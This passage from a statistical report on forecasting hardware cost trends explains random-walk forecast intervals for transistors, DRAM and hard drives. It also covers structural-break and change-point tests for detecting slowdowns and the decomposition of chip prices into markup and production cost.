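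A 20% error for milk is not comparable to a 20% error for DRAM, so each error was divided by the K estimated from its own window. The model predicts the same distribution of adjusted errors for every technology, which allowed the results to be pooled.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but with independent shocks the formula gave mean squared errors only about half as large as those observed. Setting θ to 0.63 brought the predictions into line at nearly all horizons, although the observed errors one and two years ahead were still somewhat high. Simulations of 10,000 artificial datasets, with the same number and length of series, tested whether chance could explain the remaining mismatch. With θ at 0.63, the simulated errors differed from the predicted distribution at least as much as the real ones did in 16% to 21% of cases, depending on the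 measure, so the data were compatible with the model. With θ at 0.25, the figure was about 1% or less, and with independent shocks the fit was even worse.

This test is less demanding than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the same errors. Still, they had only one number to adjust, and it could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons at once.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used the trend-stationary model, which Farmer and Lafond later found less accurate at short horizons. The study fitted trend lines to 62 technologies and extended them, so its forecasts started from the line even when the latest price was far from it. For example, its forecast for solar electricity began with a sharp one-year drop because recent prices had been above the line.

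Farmer and Lafond's method has held up reasonably well. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still rank extrapolation over time as one of the two best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs. The other uses cumulative production, and Lafond and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. Baumgärtner and Farmer say it is still an open question which method is best.

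### Do breaks ruin forecasts?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their series contain clear structural breaks. They did not model these breaks, so the hindcast errors already include any error the breaks caused. They conclude from the size of those errors that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

The best support for a constant trend rate comes from a test of the window length. Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 8, 12 and 16, roughly as they should if the rate were constant. If trend rates changed often, lengthening the window beyond some point would make forecasts worse by adding outdated data. Windows of up to 35 changes gave similar results, but only five technologies had records that long.

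However, the model needed a θ of 0.63 to explain the errors, which is higher than the individual series would suggest. Their own records give estimates of 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM and −0.15 for hard drives, and the average over all the technologies with usable estimates is 0.27. Lafond and colleagues say they include carry-over partly to make the theoretical errors as large as the observed ones. A trend rate that shifts occasionally would also make errors larger than the simple formula predicts, so some of what the model treats as carry-over could be the effect of breaks.

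In the hindcasts, costs at long horizons also tended to end up higher than forecast, which is what unforeseen slowdowns would produce. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance for horizons up to 11 years. They found evidence of it at longer horizons, but from far fewer technologies.

The study's results apply to averages across technologies. A forecaster who extrapolates the cost trends of many technologies can expect errors of roughly the predicted size, but any one of those trends may still break and make its forecast badly wrong.

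### Intervals for transistors, memory and hard drives

DRAM shows how to calculate an interval. Farmer and Lafond have 37 yearly prices for it, and so 36 changes, with a trend rate of −0.45 and a K of 0.38. For one year ahead:

- The central forecast for the change in log cost is −0.45, which means a price of 64% of today's.
- The standard error is 0.38 × √(1 + 1/36), or 0.385.
- The 95% interval extends 2.03 × 0.385, or 0.78, either side, from −1.23 to 0.33.
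- Converting back from logarithms gives a range from 29% to 139% of today's price.

A 39% rise in the price of memory is just inside the range of ordinary years, even though the price falls by about a third in a typical year. For five years ahead, the central forecast is a change of −2.25 in the natural log of the price, with a standard error of 0.38 × √(5 + 25/36), or 0.91. The median forecast is therefore 11% of today's price, and the interval runs from about 2% to 66%.

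The same calculation for all three products, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates, gives these figures:

| | Transistors | DRAM | Hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of prices | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Trend rate | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| K | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| **Cost after one year, % of today's** | | | |
| Median forecast | 61 | 64 | 56 |
| 95% interval | 37–99 | 29–139 | 28–112 |
| **Cost after five years, % of today's** | | | |
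| Median forecast | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| 95% interval, independent shocks | 3–26 | 2–66 | 1–30 |
| 95% interval, θ = 0.63 | 2–38 | 1–118 | 1–50 |

A year in which transistors got no cheaper would fall just outside their interval, but such a year for DRAM or hard drives would fall within theirs. The bottom row is the safer guide for planning because the assumption of independent shocks failed the hindcast test. By that row, even five years without a fall in DRAM prices would be compatible with an unchanged trend.

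Epoch AI's three-year record is too short to estimate K for AI chips. Across Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, costs that fall faster also vary more, which allows a rough estimate. Their two fitted curves give a K of roughly 0.26 to 0.32 for a cost that falls about 33% a year, the rate for AI chips. If K is 0.30 and the three years count as three yearly changes, the 95% interval for five years ahead runs from about 2% to 117% of today's cost, even if shocks are independent. Over 60% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the trend rate. This K is only a guess, since the same curves overestimate K for transistors by between 28% and 67%.

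### Which technologies the test covers

Farmer and Lafond used the same θ for every technology because the series were too short to estimate a separate value for each reliably, though they doubt that θ is exactly the same for all of them.

The pooled results are weaker evidence about computers than the number of hindcasts suggests. Only four of the 53 technologies are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard drives and laser diodes. They account for about 16% of the hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. Long records produce many more hindcasts than short ones, so US milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for a fifth of the hindcasts in that range and a third of the full set of 8,212. Many of the rest are for chemicals, with data from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond found that the results did not change qualitatively when they weighted every technology equally or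 when they removed a random half of the technologies. Those checks make it unlikely that milk drives the results, but they can't show that hardware behaves like chemicals.

A more serious problem for studying breaks is that Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved. They applied this filter to each complete record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten could be excluded, along with its bad forecasts. The 13 they excluded include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The hindcasts therefore probably understate how often a promising decline stops. Researchers had also collected most of the data from published studies of falling costs, which adds another filter. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same dataset, say it is likely to have a strong sample bias.

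### Breaks hidden in the estimates

The formula uses K to measure variation in ordinary years, but if the window contains a break, K also includes variation caused by the break. The effect depends on the type of break.

A level shift mostly affects K. The shift puts one very large yearly change into the window, which widens every later interval and makes the next shift harder to notice.

A slope change distorts the estimated trend much more than the estimated volatility, K. Suppose a product has a true K of 0.24, and its halving time goes from two years to four exactly halfway through a long window. A forecaster who fits one trend to the whole window will estimate K at about 0.26, which is too close to the true value to reveal the change. The estimated trend rate will be −0.26, the average of the old rate (−0.35) and the new one (−0.17). The forecast interval will have about the right width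 but will be centered on the wrong value, and the median forecast for ten years ahead will be less than half the cost implied by the new trend.

The decline in a total cost can also slow even when the trend in each of its parts stays the same. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen about 4% a year while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. If both patterns continue, the turbine becomes a shrinking share of the total, and the cost of wind power levels off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. Similarly, if chips make up 80% of a computer's cost and get 30% cheaper every year while everything else stays the same price, the computer gets 24% cheaper in the first year but only 12% cheaper in the sixth. A random walk with one fixed trend rate doesn't account for this slowdown, but forecasting each part separately would.

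### Newer memory prices

Farmer and Lafond published their estimates in 2015, and DRAM has since given the model two difficult tests.

The first is a slowdown in the fall of DRAM prices. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020) reports that the price fell tenfold about every five years from 1957 to 2020, a trend rate of −0.46 a year, which is almost the same as Farmer and Lafond's. From 2010 it fell at only −0.16 a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes about 14 years. At that rate, the price after five years is 44% of its starting value, which is four times the median forecast but well inside the interval of 2% to 66%. After ten years it is 19%, just above the interval's upper limit of 18% but well below the limit of 45% that applies if θ is 0.63. Someone who relied on these intervals alone could have seen memory prices fall at about a third of their old rate for a decade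 without a clear signal that anything had changed.

The second is a sudden rise that is too large for any version of the model. *Memory price skyrockets* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that the contract price of one common memory chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The price multiplied by 5.5 in eleven months, when the upper limit for a whole year is 1.39. This is more than five standard errors from the forecast, and if the model were right, the probability of such a large miss would be below one in 100,000. The comparison is imperfect because a single chip's price between two chosen months can swing more than a yearly average. But memory prices in general have also risen, by more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate cited by TechSpot.

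Such a miss could mean that the trend has changed, or that DRAM is prone to larger shocks than a normal distribution implies. Farmer and Lafond looked for such shocks and found little sign of them in the technologies they studied. In their simulations, extreme shocks mainly increased forecast errors at short horizons. Their best model still slightly underestimated the errors at those horizons, so intervals for a year or two ahead may be too narrow.

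The rise will also affect future estimates. If a forecaster adds it to the 36 older changes as one more year, K goes from 0.38 to 0.52 and the trend rate from −0.45 to −0.39. The upper limit for the following year then goes from a 39% rise to a 95% rise. Leaving the rise out keeps the interval narrow but assumes that nothing like it will happen again. A forecaster should at least calculate the interval both ways, and should re-estimate the trend rate and K from current prices before using either. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a downloadable collection of past and present prices per gigabyte, has the data to do this for DRAM, flash memory and hard drives.

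## Testing for a break in past data and in new data

Each forecast interval covers one future price, so a slowdown can go on for years without pushing any price outside its interval. Break tests are more sensitive because they combine evidence from several years. But they are easy to misuse, mostly by choosing the break date after looking at the chart or by repeating the test until it gives a significant result.

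The examples below use one invented series. Its first ten yearly changes average exactly −0.50 and its last eight average −0.25, so the trend rate halves after year 10. Its shocks are about as large as those of transistors, for which K is 0.24.

| | Yearly change in log cost |
|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | −0.62, −0.31, −0.75, −0.44, −0.20, −0.58, −0.83, −0.47, −0.15, −0.65 |
| Years 11–18 | −0.30, −0.05, −0.41, −0.22, 0.08, −0.52, −0.18, −0.40 |

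### One break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for this case in 1960. In the *Chow test*, the forecaster fits the data twice, once with a single set of coefficients and once with separate sets before and after the date, and compares the squared errors:

F = [(S₀ − S₁) ÷ k] ÷ [S₁ ÷ (N − 2k)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₁ is the total from the two separate fits, N is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients that may change. The first bracket measures how much the extra coefficients improve the fit, and the second measures the noise that remains.

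With yearly changes, the only coefficient is the average, so k is 1. For a break after year 10, S₀ is 1.024 and S₁ is 0.746, which gives an F of 5.96. In an unbroken series of this length, F would exceed 4.49 only 5% of the time, so the break is statistically significant (P = 0.03). When k is 1, F is also the square of the t-statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. Here the averages differ by 0.25, or 2.44 standard errors.

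The F test assumes that prices are equally noisy before and after the date. Hansen prefers the *Wald test*, which estimates the noise separately for each period. The Wald test makes little difference here, giving a statistic of 6.1 instead of 5.96.

The P value of 0.03 is valid only if the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the price data, for example because a manufacturer changed its process that year. A forecaster who chose year 10 because the chart seems to bend there has in effect tested many dates.

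### One break at an unknown date

The *Quandt–Andrews test* makes that search explicit by calculating F for every candidate date and keeping the largest value. In the invented series, F is 4.8 for a break after year 7, 5.6 after year 8, 3.0 after year 9, 5.96 after year 10 and 5.0 after year 11. The largest F is at the true date, but 4.49 is no longer the right cut-off, because even in an unbroken series the averages before and after some date will differ by chance, and the test will select that date.

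*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) reports simulations of how large the maximum becomes by chance in long series. With one coefficient and a 5% false alarm rate, the cut-off is 3.79 if the forecaster tests only the midpoint, 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70% of the record and 9.71 if it covers the middle 90%. These cut-offs correspond to differences of 1.9, 2.9 and 3.1 standard errors. The maximum for the invented series is below even 7.12, the 10% cut-off for the middle 70%. The break in its 18 numbers is therefore significant only if the forecaster knew the date beforehand.

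These cut-offs are too low for short records. Hansen applied the test to a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth, with about 200 quarterly observations, and got a P value of 0.008 from the standard tables. He simulated many series with no break, ran the same search on each, and found that 10.6% of them had a statistic at least as large. Hardware series often have only 20 to 40 yearly observations, so their analysts should always simulate their own cut-offs. They can generate several thousand unbroken series with the same length and volatility as their data, repeat the search on each, and record the largest statistic. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

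The date with the largest F is also the usual estimate of when the break happened, but it is often imprecise. A formula by the econometrician Jushan Bai gives a 90% confidence interval of about 7.7 × K²/δ² years either side of the estimate, where δ is the change in the trend rate. For the invented series, that is nearly six years either side, so the break could have come almost any time from year 4 to year 16. If the trend rate of DRAM halved, the interval would extend 22 years either side.

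Even these intervals may be too narrow when the break is small. Hansen estimated that the possible break in US growth came in late 1980. Bai's method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while a method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gave one from 1981 to 2011. An estimated break date that matches an event is therefore weak evidence that the event caused a slowdown.

### Several breaks

A long record may contain more than one break. The standard method of testing for multiple breaks is the three-part *Bai–Perron procedure*, which Casini and Perron (2018) describe in their review of the field, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*.

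The first is least-squares segmentation. For a given number of breaks, a program finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, subject to a minimum length for each segment. To avoid trying every combination of dates, which would be slow, the program calculates the squared error of each possible segment once. A series of N observations has at most N(N + 1)/2 segments, or 171 for the invented series. The program then finds the best one-break split of the first four years, the first five years and so on, and uses those results to find the best two-break splits, then the best three-break splits. With segments of at least three years, the best single break in the invented series comes after year 10 and leaves a squared error of 0.746. The best two breaks, after years 10 and 15, leave 0.681.

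The second part is the *double maximum test*, which checks for any breaks when the forecaster doesn't know how many to expect. It finds the largest statistic for one break, for two breaks and so on up to a limit, usually five, and then takes the largest of those. This helps most when breaks offset each other. If a trend slows for six years and then returns to its old rate, any single break date leaves some ordinary years mixed with the slow ones, so a one-break test may miss both changes. In the invented series, F is 5.96 for one break and 3.8 for two. The maximum is still 5.96, and searching over more possibilities can only raise the cut-off above 8.68, so the test finds no break.

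The third part, the *sequential test*, determines the number of breaks. After accepting one break, the forecaster tests for another within each of the two segments, and continues until no further break is significant. A second break in the invented series has an F of only 1.4. Casini and Perron recommend using the double maximum test first and, if it is significant, starting the sequence from at least one break, because a sequence that starts from zero sometimes stops too early.

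Yearly hardware data can't support many breaks. Five breaks in 37 yearly changes would leave about six years per segment, and the standard error of each trend rate for transistors would be about 0.10.

### Price levels or yearly changes

Many analysts look for a break by fitting straight lines to the log price instead of its yearly changes. Summing the changes in the invented series gives 19 yearly log price levels. A Chow test on these levels, allowing both the height and slope of the line to change after year 10, gives an F of 55 against a cut-off of 3.7. The test on yearly changes gave an F of 5.96.

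If costs follow a random walk, most of the apparent strength of a test on price levels is false, because past shocks stay in the price. Three bad years in a row produce three unusual yearly changes, but they shift the price level in every year from then on, and the Chow formula treats each shifted level as independent evidence. On a long enough random walk, a test of levels is almost certain to find a break that never happened. Testing the yearly changes avoids this error because each change contains only that year's shock.

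The opposite mistake does less harm. If costs return to a fixed line, a test on yearly changes still has roughly the right false alarm rate or a lower one, but it discards useful information because an average change uses only the first and last prices in a period.

Two tests are designed for a forecaster who does not know which model holds. The *Perron–Yabu test* first estimates α, the fraction of a deviation from trend that carries over to the next year. It then subtracts α times the previous year's log cost from each year's log cost and tests the result for a break. This is a test of levels if α is 0 and of yearly changes if α is 1. Estimates of α tend to be too low in short records, so the method corrects for that bias. It also rounds α up to 1 when the estimate is within about 1/√N of 1, where N is the number of years. With 37 years of prices, the test treats the series as a random walk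 if the estimate is above 0.84.

The *Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor test* takes a weighted average of two statistics, one calculated from levels and the other from changes. The weights depend on which model the data resemble more closely, and a correction makes the same cut-off valid under either model. If the break date is unknown, the forecaster uses the largest value of each statistic over a range of dates. According to Casini and Perron, the Perron–Yabu test has more power overall, though Perron co-developed that test.

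Neither test can show much about α from 20 yearly prices, so hardware analysts should rely mainly on yearly changes, which fits the random walk that Farmer and Lafond favoured. If a break appears only in levels, other evidence is needed to support it.

### How long it takes to detect a halved trend rate

With n yearly changes after a known break date and m before it, the standard error of the difference between the two average rates is

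K√(1/n + 1/m)

The table applies this to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three products, assuming the trend rate suddenly halves at the end of each product's record.

| | Transistors | Hard drives | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly changes before the break (m) | 37 | 19 | 36 |
| Change in trend rate | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.225 |
| Years to reach two standard errors | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Same, with carry-over of θ = 0.63 | 9 | 19 | 55 |
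| Years to reach 80% power | 9 | 20 | 60 |
| Years to reach 2.95 standard errors | 11 | 24 | 80 |

For transistors after five years, the standard error is 0.24 × √(1/5 + 1/37), or 0.114, so the change of 0.25 is just over two standard errors. The chance of a significant result is still only about 50%, because a change of two standard errors puts the average result right at the cut-off. Raising that chance to 80% takes nine years. The last row applies to a forecaster who has to search for the break date, and is approximate because it uses the long-series cut-off of 8.68.

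By the time the difference reaches two standard errors, a forecaster still using the old trend will on average have underestimated the cost of transistors by a factor of 3.5, hard drives by a factor of 7.6 and DRAM by a factor of 46.

If costs follow a random walk with independent shocks, collecting prices more often does not make the estimated trend rate more precise. Quarterly changes have half the standard deviation of yearly ones, but the trend per quarter is only a quarter as large. The ratio of trend to standard deviation is therefore halved, which exactly offsets the benefit of having four times as many observations. The precision of the trend rate depends on how many years the data span. Quarterly prices do help an analyst see when a shock began and whether it faded.

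### The most recent years

The usual search for a break at an unknown date does not test dates in the first and last 15% of the record. Near either end, one of the two averages depends on only a few years, so a single odd price can produce a large F. Andrews's figures show that including those dates also raises the cut-off for every other date. If no dates were excluded, the cut-off would grow without limit as the record lengthened.

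Under the 15% rule, a break that began after 37 years of changes in transistor costs would not be a candidate date until seven more years had passed. The test can still react to an excluded break, because the later years also affect the averages for earlier candidate dates, but it will date the break too early.

In *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, Otto and Breitung (2020) measured the loss of power in simulations with 200 observations in which the average shifted by 0.8 standard deviations. The test with 15% exclusions detected the break almost every time when it came 60% of the way through, but only 47% of the time when it came 90% of the way through. An older test, which sums forecast errors from the start of the record, detected the late break only 6% of the time, barely more often than it gave a false alarm. The errors before the break add only noise to that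 sum, so Otto and Breitung sum the errors backwards from the latest observation, which raised the detection rate for the late break to 56%.

Late breaks are also hard to date. In simulations with 100 observations and a break at observation 95, the usual estimate of the break date had a root-mean-square error of 43 observations. Otto and Breitung's backward method cut this to 24, which is still a large error for a break only five observations before the end of the sample.

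Andrews also devised a test for breaks at the end of a record, which Hansen recommends for recent breaks. It compares the last few years with every earlier stretch of the same length. In a simplified version applied at the end of year 13 of the invented series, the last three changes average −0.25. This is further from −0.50 than the average of any of the eight three-year stretches in years 1 to 10. Even without a break, the latest of nine stretches would be the most extreme about one time in nine, so the P value cannot be lower than about 0.11. A P value of 0.05 would require at least 21 earlier changes.

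### Monitoring new prices with a cumulative sum

A forecaster who repeats the same test each year as new data arrive risks another false alarm each time. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that anyone who does this for long enough will report a nonexistent break with probability one. Monitoring new data therefore needs its own methods.

The best-known is the *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The forecaster specifies the old trend rate, the new rate to watch for, and K. Each year's change x then gets a score, the logarithm of how probable it is under the new rate divided by how probable it is under the old one. With normally distributed shocks the score is

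score = (δ/K²) × (x − midpoint of the two rates)

For old and new rates of −0.50 and −0.25, this is 4.34 × (x + 0.375). The chart keeps a running total W and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ)

The forecaster declares a break when W reaches a chosen threshold. The scores are negative on average before a break, so W stays near zero, but they are positive on average afterwards, so W climbs. The reset keeps negative scores from long ago from delaying the detection of a break.

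The table follows the invented series from year 11, with the results of two other methods explained below.

| Year | Yearly change | CUSUM total | Chu sum | Chu boundary | Bayesian probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.59 | 4% |
| 12 | −0.05 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 14% |
| 13 | −0.41 | 1.58 | 0.84 | 2.85 | 15% |
| 14 | −0.22 | 2.26 | 1.12 | 2.98 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.08 | 4.23 | 1.77 | 3.10 | 44% |
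| 16 | −0.52 | 3.60 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 34% |
| 17 | −0.18 | 4.45 | 1.89 | 3.33 | 41% |
| 18 | −0.40 | 4.34 | 1.88 | 3.44 | 39% |

In year 15, when the price rose, the score was 4.34 × (0.08 + 0.375), or 1.97, raising the total from 2.26 to 4.23. In the ten years before the break, the total never went above 0.98.

### Delay and false alarms

A lower threshold catches breaks earlier but produces more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a small shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. The chart detected the shift after 60 more observations with a threshold of 2, but gave a false alarm at observation 112 when the threshold was 1.

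Statisticians measure false alarms by the *average run length*, the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. An approximation by David Siegmund gives both this and the average delay:

time to false alarm ≈ (e^y − y − 1) ÷ D

delay after a break ≈ (e^(−y) + y − 1) ÷ D

D, the average yearly rise in the total after a break, is δ²/2K², and y is the threshold plus 1.17δ/K. The table gives the average number of years it takes to detect a halving of a trend rate.

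| Average time to a false alarm | Transistors | Hard drives | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 years | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 50 years | 4.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 years | 5.7 | 6.9 | 12.1 |

For the invented series, the four thresholds are 0.93, 1.46, 2.24 and 2.87. The lowest gives a false alarm in year 9. The others detect the break in years 12, 14 and 15.

This trade-off is hard to improve by designing a different chart. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how in 1971 he considered every method that keeps the average run length above a given level. Lorden proved that, among these methods, Page's chart comes close to the smallest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. According to Xie and colleagues, later work showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal.

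The proof assumes that the forecaster knows both trend rates and K, so the delays in the table are optimistic. An old trend rate estimated from ten years of data with a K of 0.24 has a standard error of 0.08. If the true rate was −0.42 instead of −0.50, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 20 years would give one about every 10 years.

An alarm also doesn't identify the type of break. Even at the strictest of the four thresholds, a single 33% price rise is enough to set off an alarm from zero, and the cause could be a shortage that ends within a year.

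### Monitoring when the old trend is uncertain

The procedures of Chu and colleagues allow for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate the old trend. They also limit false alarms in a stricter way. A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough, but Chu and colleagues set the chance of ever giving one at a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. One procedure tracks how far the updated estimate of the trend moves from the original one. The other, used in the table above, is a cumulative sum of forecast errors:

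1. Forecast each new change as the average of all earlier changes.
2. Divide the forecast error by √(1 + 1/j), where j is the number of earlier changes, because an average over fewer years is less certain.
3. Add up these adjusted errors from the start of monitoring, and divide the sum by K√T, where T is the number of changes in the original record.
4. Declare a break if the sum, ignoring its sign, exceeds √(r(ln r − ln α²)), where r is the total number of changes so far divided by T, and α here is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

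With T = 10 and α = 0.05, the sum has reached only 1.88 by year 18, when the boundary is 3.44. Waiting longer would probably not help, because the forecast in step 1 gradually adjusts to the new rate, so the errors shrink while the boundary keeps rising. Even if the new rate continued forever, the sum would on average peak at about 86% of the boundary and then drop further below it, so the alarm would go off only if random shocks happened to push the sum across the boundary. This method cannot reliably detect a halved trend rate with only ten years of history.

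Longer records help, but the method is still slow. In Otto and Breitung's simulations with an original record of 200 observations, the method took an average of 70 observations to detect a break that came 100 observations into the monitoring period. A version of their backward method, which checks sums starting from every date since monitoring began, took 28. Some of that difference arises because the older method is more conservative, giving false alarms in 2.2% of simulations, compared with 3.8% for the newer one.

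### Bayesian change-point detection

A third approach calculates the probability that a break has happened. The algorithm in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a probability to every possible *run length*, the time since the last break, and updates these probabilities with each new observation. The forecaster has to assume in advance a *hazard rate*, which is the chance of a break each year, and a range of trend rates that might follow a break.

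The last column of the monitoring table assumes a hazard rate of 1 in 20. It also assumes that trend rates after a break are normally distributed around −0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that a slowdown and an acceleration are equally likely. At the end of year 10, all the probability is on "no break so far". Each year the calculation has four steps:

1. Move 5% of the probability of every existing run to a new run that starts this year.
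2. For each run, calculate how probable this year's change is, given the changes that belong to that run. A new run has no data yet, so its forecast comes from the assumed range of trend rates.
3. Multiply each run's probability by the result of step 2.
4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Before the year 11 price arrives, the old run has a probability of 95% and the new run 5%. The change of −0.30 is slightly more probable under the old run (relative densities of 0.70 and 0.59), so the probability of a break falls from 5% to 4%. The price rise in year 15 is much less probable under the old run than under the new one, so the probability of a break rises from 20% to 44%.

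By year 18 the probability is 39%, but most of that comes from the assumed hazard rate. At a rate of 1 in 20, the chance of at least one break in eight years is already 34% before the forecaster sees any prices. At a rate of 1 in 50, the result in year 18 would be 18%. A forecaster who reports such a probability should therefore report the hazard rate with it. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on much longer series, including 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the data can outweigh the initial assumption.

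The method is still useful for short series because it produces a forecast without first deciding whether a break has occurred. Averaging over all the possible runs gives an expected change of −0.37 for year 19, which is between the old rate and the new one.

### Testing several series together

Related products offer a way to get more evidence without waiting. Suppose J products have the same volatility and their trend rates all change by the same amount in the same year. If ρ is the correlation between the shocks of any two products, the variance of their average yearly change is

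K² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) ÷ J

If the trend rate halves, the change takes 17 years to reach two standard errors using DRAM data alone. With four products that each behave like DRAM, it takes four years if their shocks are independent, nine years if the correlation between shocks is 0.5, and 15 years if it is 0.9. The benefit of adding products depends on finding ones that share the technology but not the market shocks. Four types of memory chip from the same three manufacturers may add little, because a shortage is likely to raise all their prices at once.

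If the products differ in volatility or in the size of the change, the forecaster can use a version of the largest-statistic test that searches for one date across all the series. Casini and Perron report that estimating the series together can make the results substantially more precise. They also describe a test of whether the breaks share a date, with a shared date as the null hypothesis. This test has little power in short records, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of a common cause. Even a well-established common date has several possible explanations, since an inflation surge or a shared shortage can change the trend in every series in the same year.

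## Telling technology from profit margins in processor and memory prices

A structural break test can show that prices began to fall faster or slower, but not why. The price of a chip is its production cost multiplied by the seller's *markup*, so prices fall faster when engineers find cheaper ways to make chips or when competition reduces the markup. The right forecast depends on which of these happened, because manufacturers can go on cutting costs for decades, but a markup can't shrink for long before the seller loses money.

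Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel tried to separate the effects of technology and profit margins in a Federal Reserve study of chip prices from 1975 to 2004. (Oliner and Sichel later worked with Byrne on the processor index that Flamm disputed.) Their method requires a price index, chipmakers' financial accounts and a count of chips shipped. Analysts can also apply much of it to the memory shortage that began in 2025.

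### Breaks in chip prices from 1975 to 2004

Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel used three price indexes: a yearly one for all integrated circuits and a quarterly one for DRAM, both starting in 1975, and a quarterly one for processors starting in 1987. All three use the Federal Reserve's monthly price data from 1992 onwards and other sources for earlier years, so each index changes source two or three years before the first suspected break.

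| Average yearly change in price | 1975–88 | 1988–94 | 1994–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All integrated circuits | −24.3% | −18.6% | −47.1% | −28.2% |
| Processors | – | −30.0% | −63.1% | −40.5% |
| DRAM | −31.0% | −22.5% | −48.3% | −11.1% |

The price of a processor of a given quality halved about every 23 months before 1994, every 8 months from 1994 to 2001, and every 16 months after that, which was still faster than before 1994.

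The economists could not reject a random walk using unit root tests, so they ran the Bai–Perron procedure on changes in log price. They allowed at most two breaks.

| | Test for any break (5% cut-off: 8.0) | Date of first break | Test for a second break (5% cut-off: 10.1) | Date of second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 40.3 | Q2 1994 | 15.8 | Q4 2001 |
| DRAM | 8.6 | Q4 1995 | 9.4 | Q4 2001 |
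| All integrated circuits | 7.4 | 1995 | 7.3 | – |

Both processor breaks are clearly significant. The 2001 break in DRAM prices and the 1995 break for all integrated circuits are significant only at the 10% level, where the cut-offs are 8.5 and 6.6 respectively. These cut-offs come from standard tables, which Hansen found too low for a series of about 200 observations, and the DRAM index has only 120 quarters. A statistic of 8.6 might not exceed a simulated cut-off, but one of 40.3 almost certainly would.

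The evidence is weaker for DRAM, even though its slowdown after 2001 was larger than that of processors. The economists attribute this to volatility. DRAM prices fell rapidly from late 1995 to mid-1998, after makers had greatly expanded capacity, and then held nearly steady until late 2000. The data also covered only three years after the 2001 break.

### Splitting a price into markup and cost

The study starts from an identity:

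price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

The first term on the right is the markup. It can be calculated from a company's *operating margin*, the share of sales revenue left after all the costs of running the business. If the margin is π, then cost is a fraction 1 − π of the price, and

markup = 1 ÷ (1 − π)

A margin of 20% means a markup of 1.25, and a margin of 50% means a markup of 2.

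The economists used Intel's accounts for processors and, for DRAM, those of Micron, the only major American DRAM maker. They left out Intel's profits from selling shares in other companies, which made up more than a third of its net income in 2000, and Micron's sideline in personal computers. They also subtracted an estimate of the value of stock options granted to employees, which neither company counted as a labour cost. They then divided each company's remaining operating costs by the number of transistors in the chips it shipped to get the cost per transistor.

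Price per transistor leaves out improvements in a chip other than cheaper transistors. The *residual* is the difference between the rate of change in price per transistor and that of the quality-adjusted price index. It includes better chip design and what buyers will pay for it, but also any error in the other figures.

| Average yearly change (residual in percentage points) | DRAM 1990–95 | DRAM 1995–2001 | DRAM 2001–04 | Processors 1988–94 | Processors 1994–2001 | Processors 2001–04 |
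|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | −14.9% | −53.6% | −11.1% | −30.0% | −63.1% | −40.5% |
| Markup | +14.5% | −14.7% | +10.9% | +2.8% | −5.3% | +11.2% |
| Cost per transistor | −24.6% | −45.0% | −24.8% | −32.1% | −34.7% | −25.5% |
| Residual | −1.2 | −0.5 | +5.5 | +0.2 | −25.0 | −23.4 |

(The columns do not add up exactly because markup and cost multiply. For DRAM in 1990–95, 1.145 × 0.754 is 0.863, a fall of about 14% a year in price per transistor.)

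In the early 1990s Micron cut its cost per transistor by a quarter each year, but its prices fell by only 15% a year because its markup was growing. After 1995 costs fell faster and the markup shrank, so prices fell faster than costs. Compounded over each period, these rates imply that Micron's markup roughly doubled in the five years to 1995 and then fell by about 60% in the six years to 2001.

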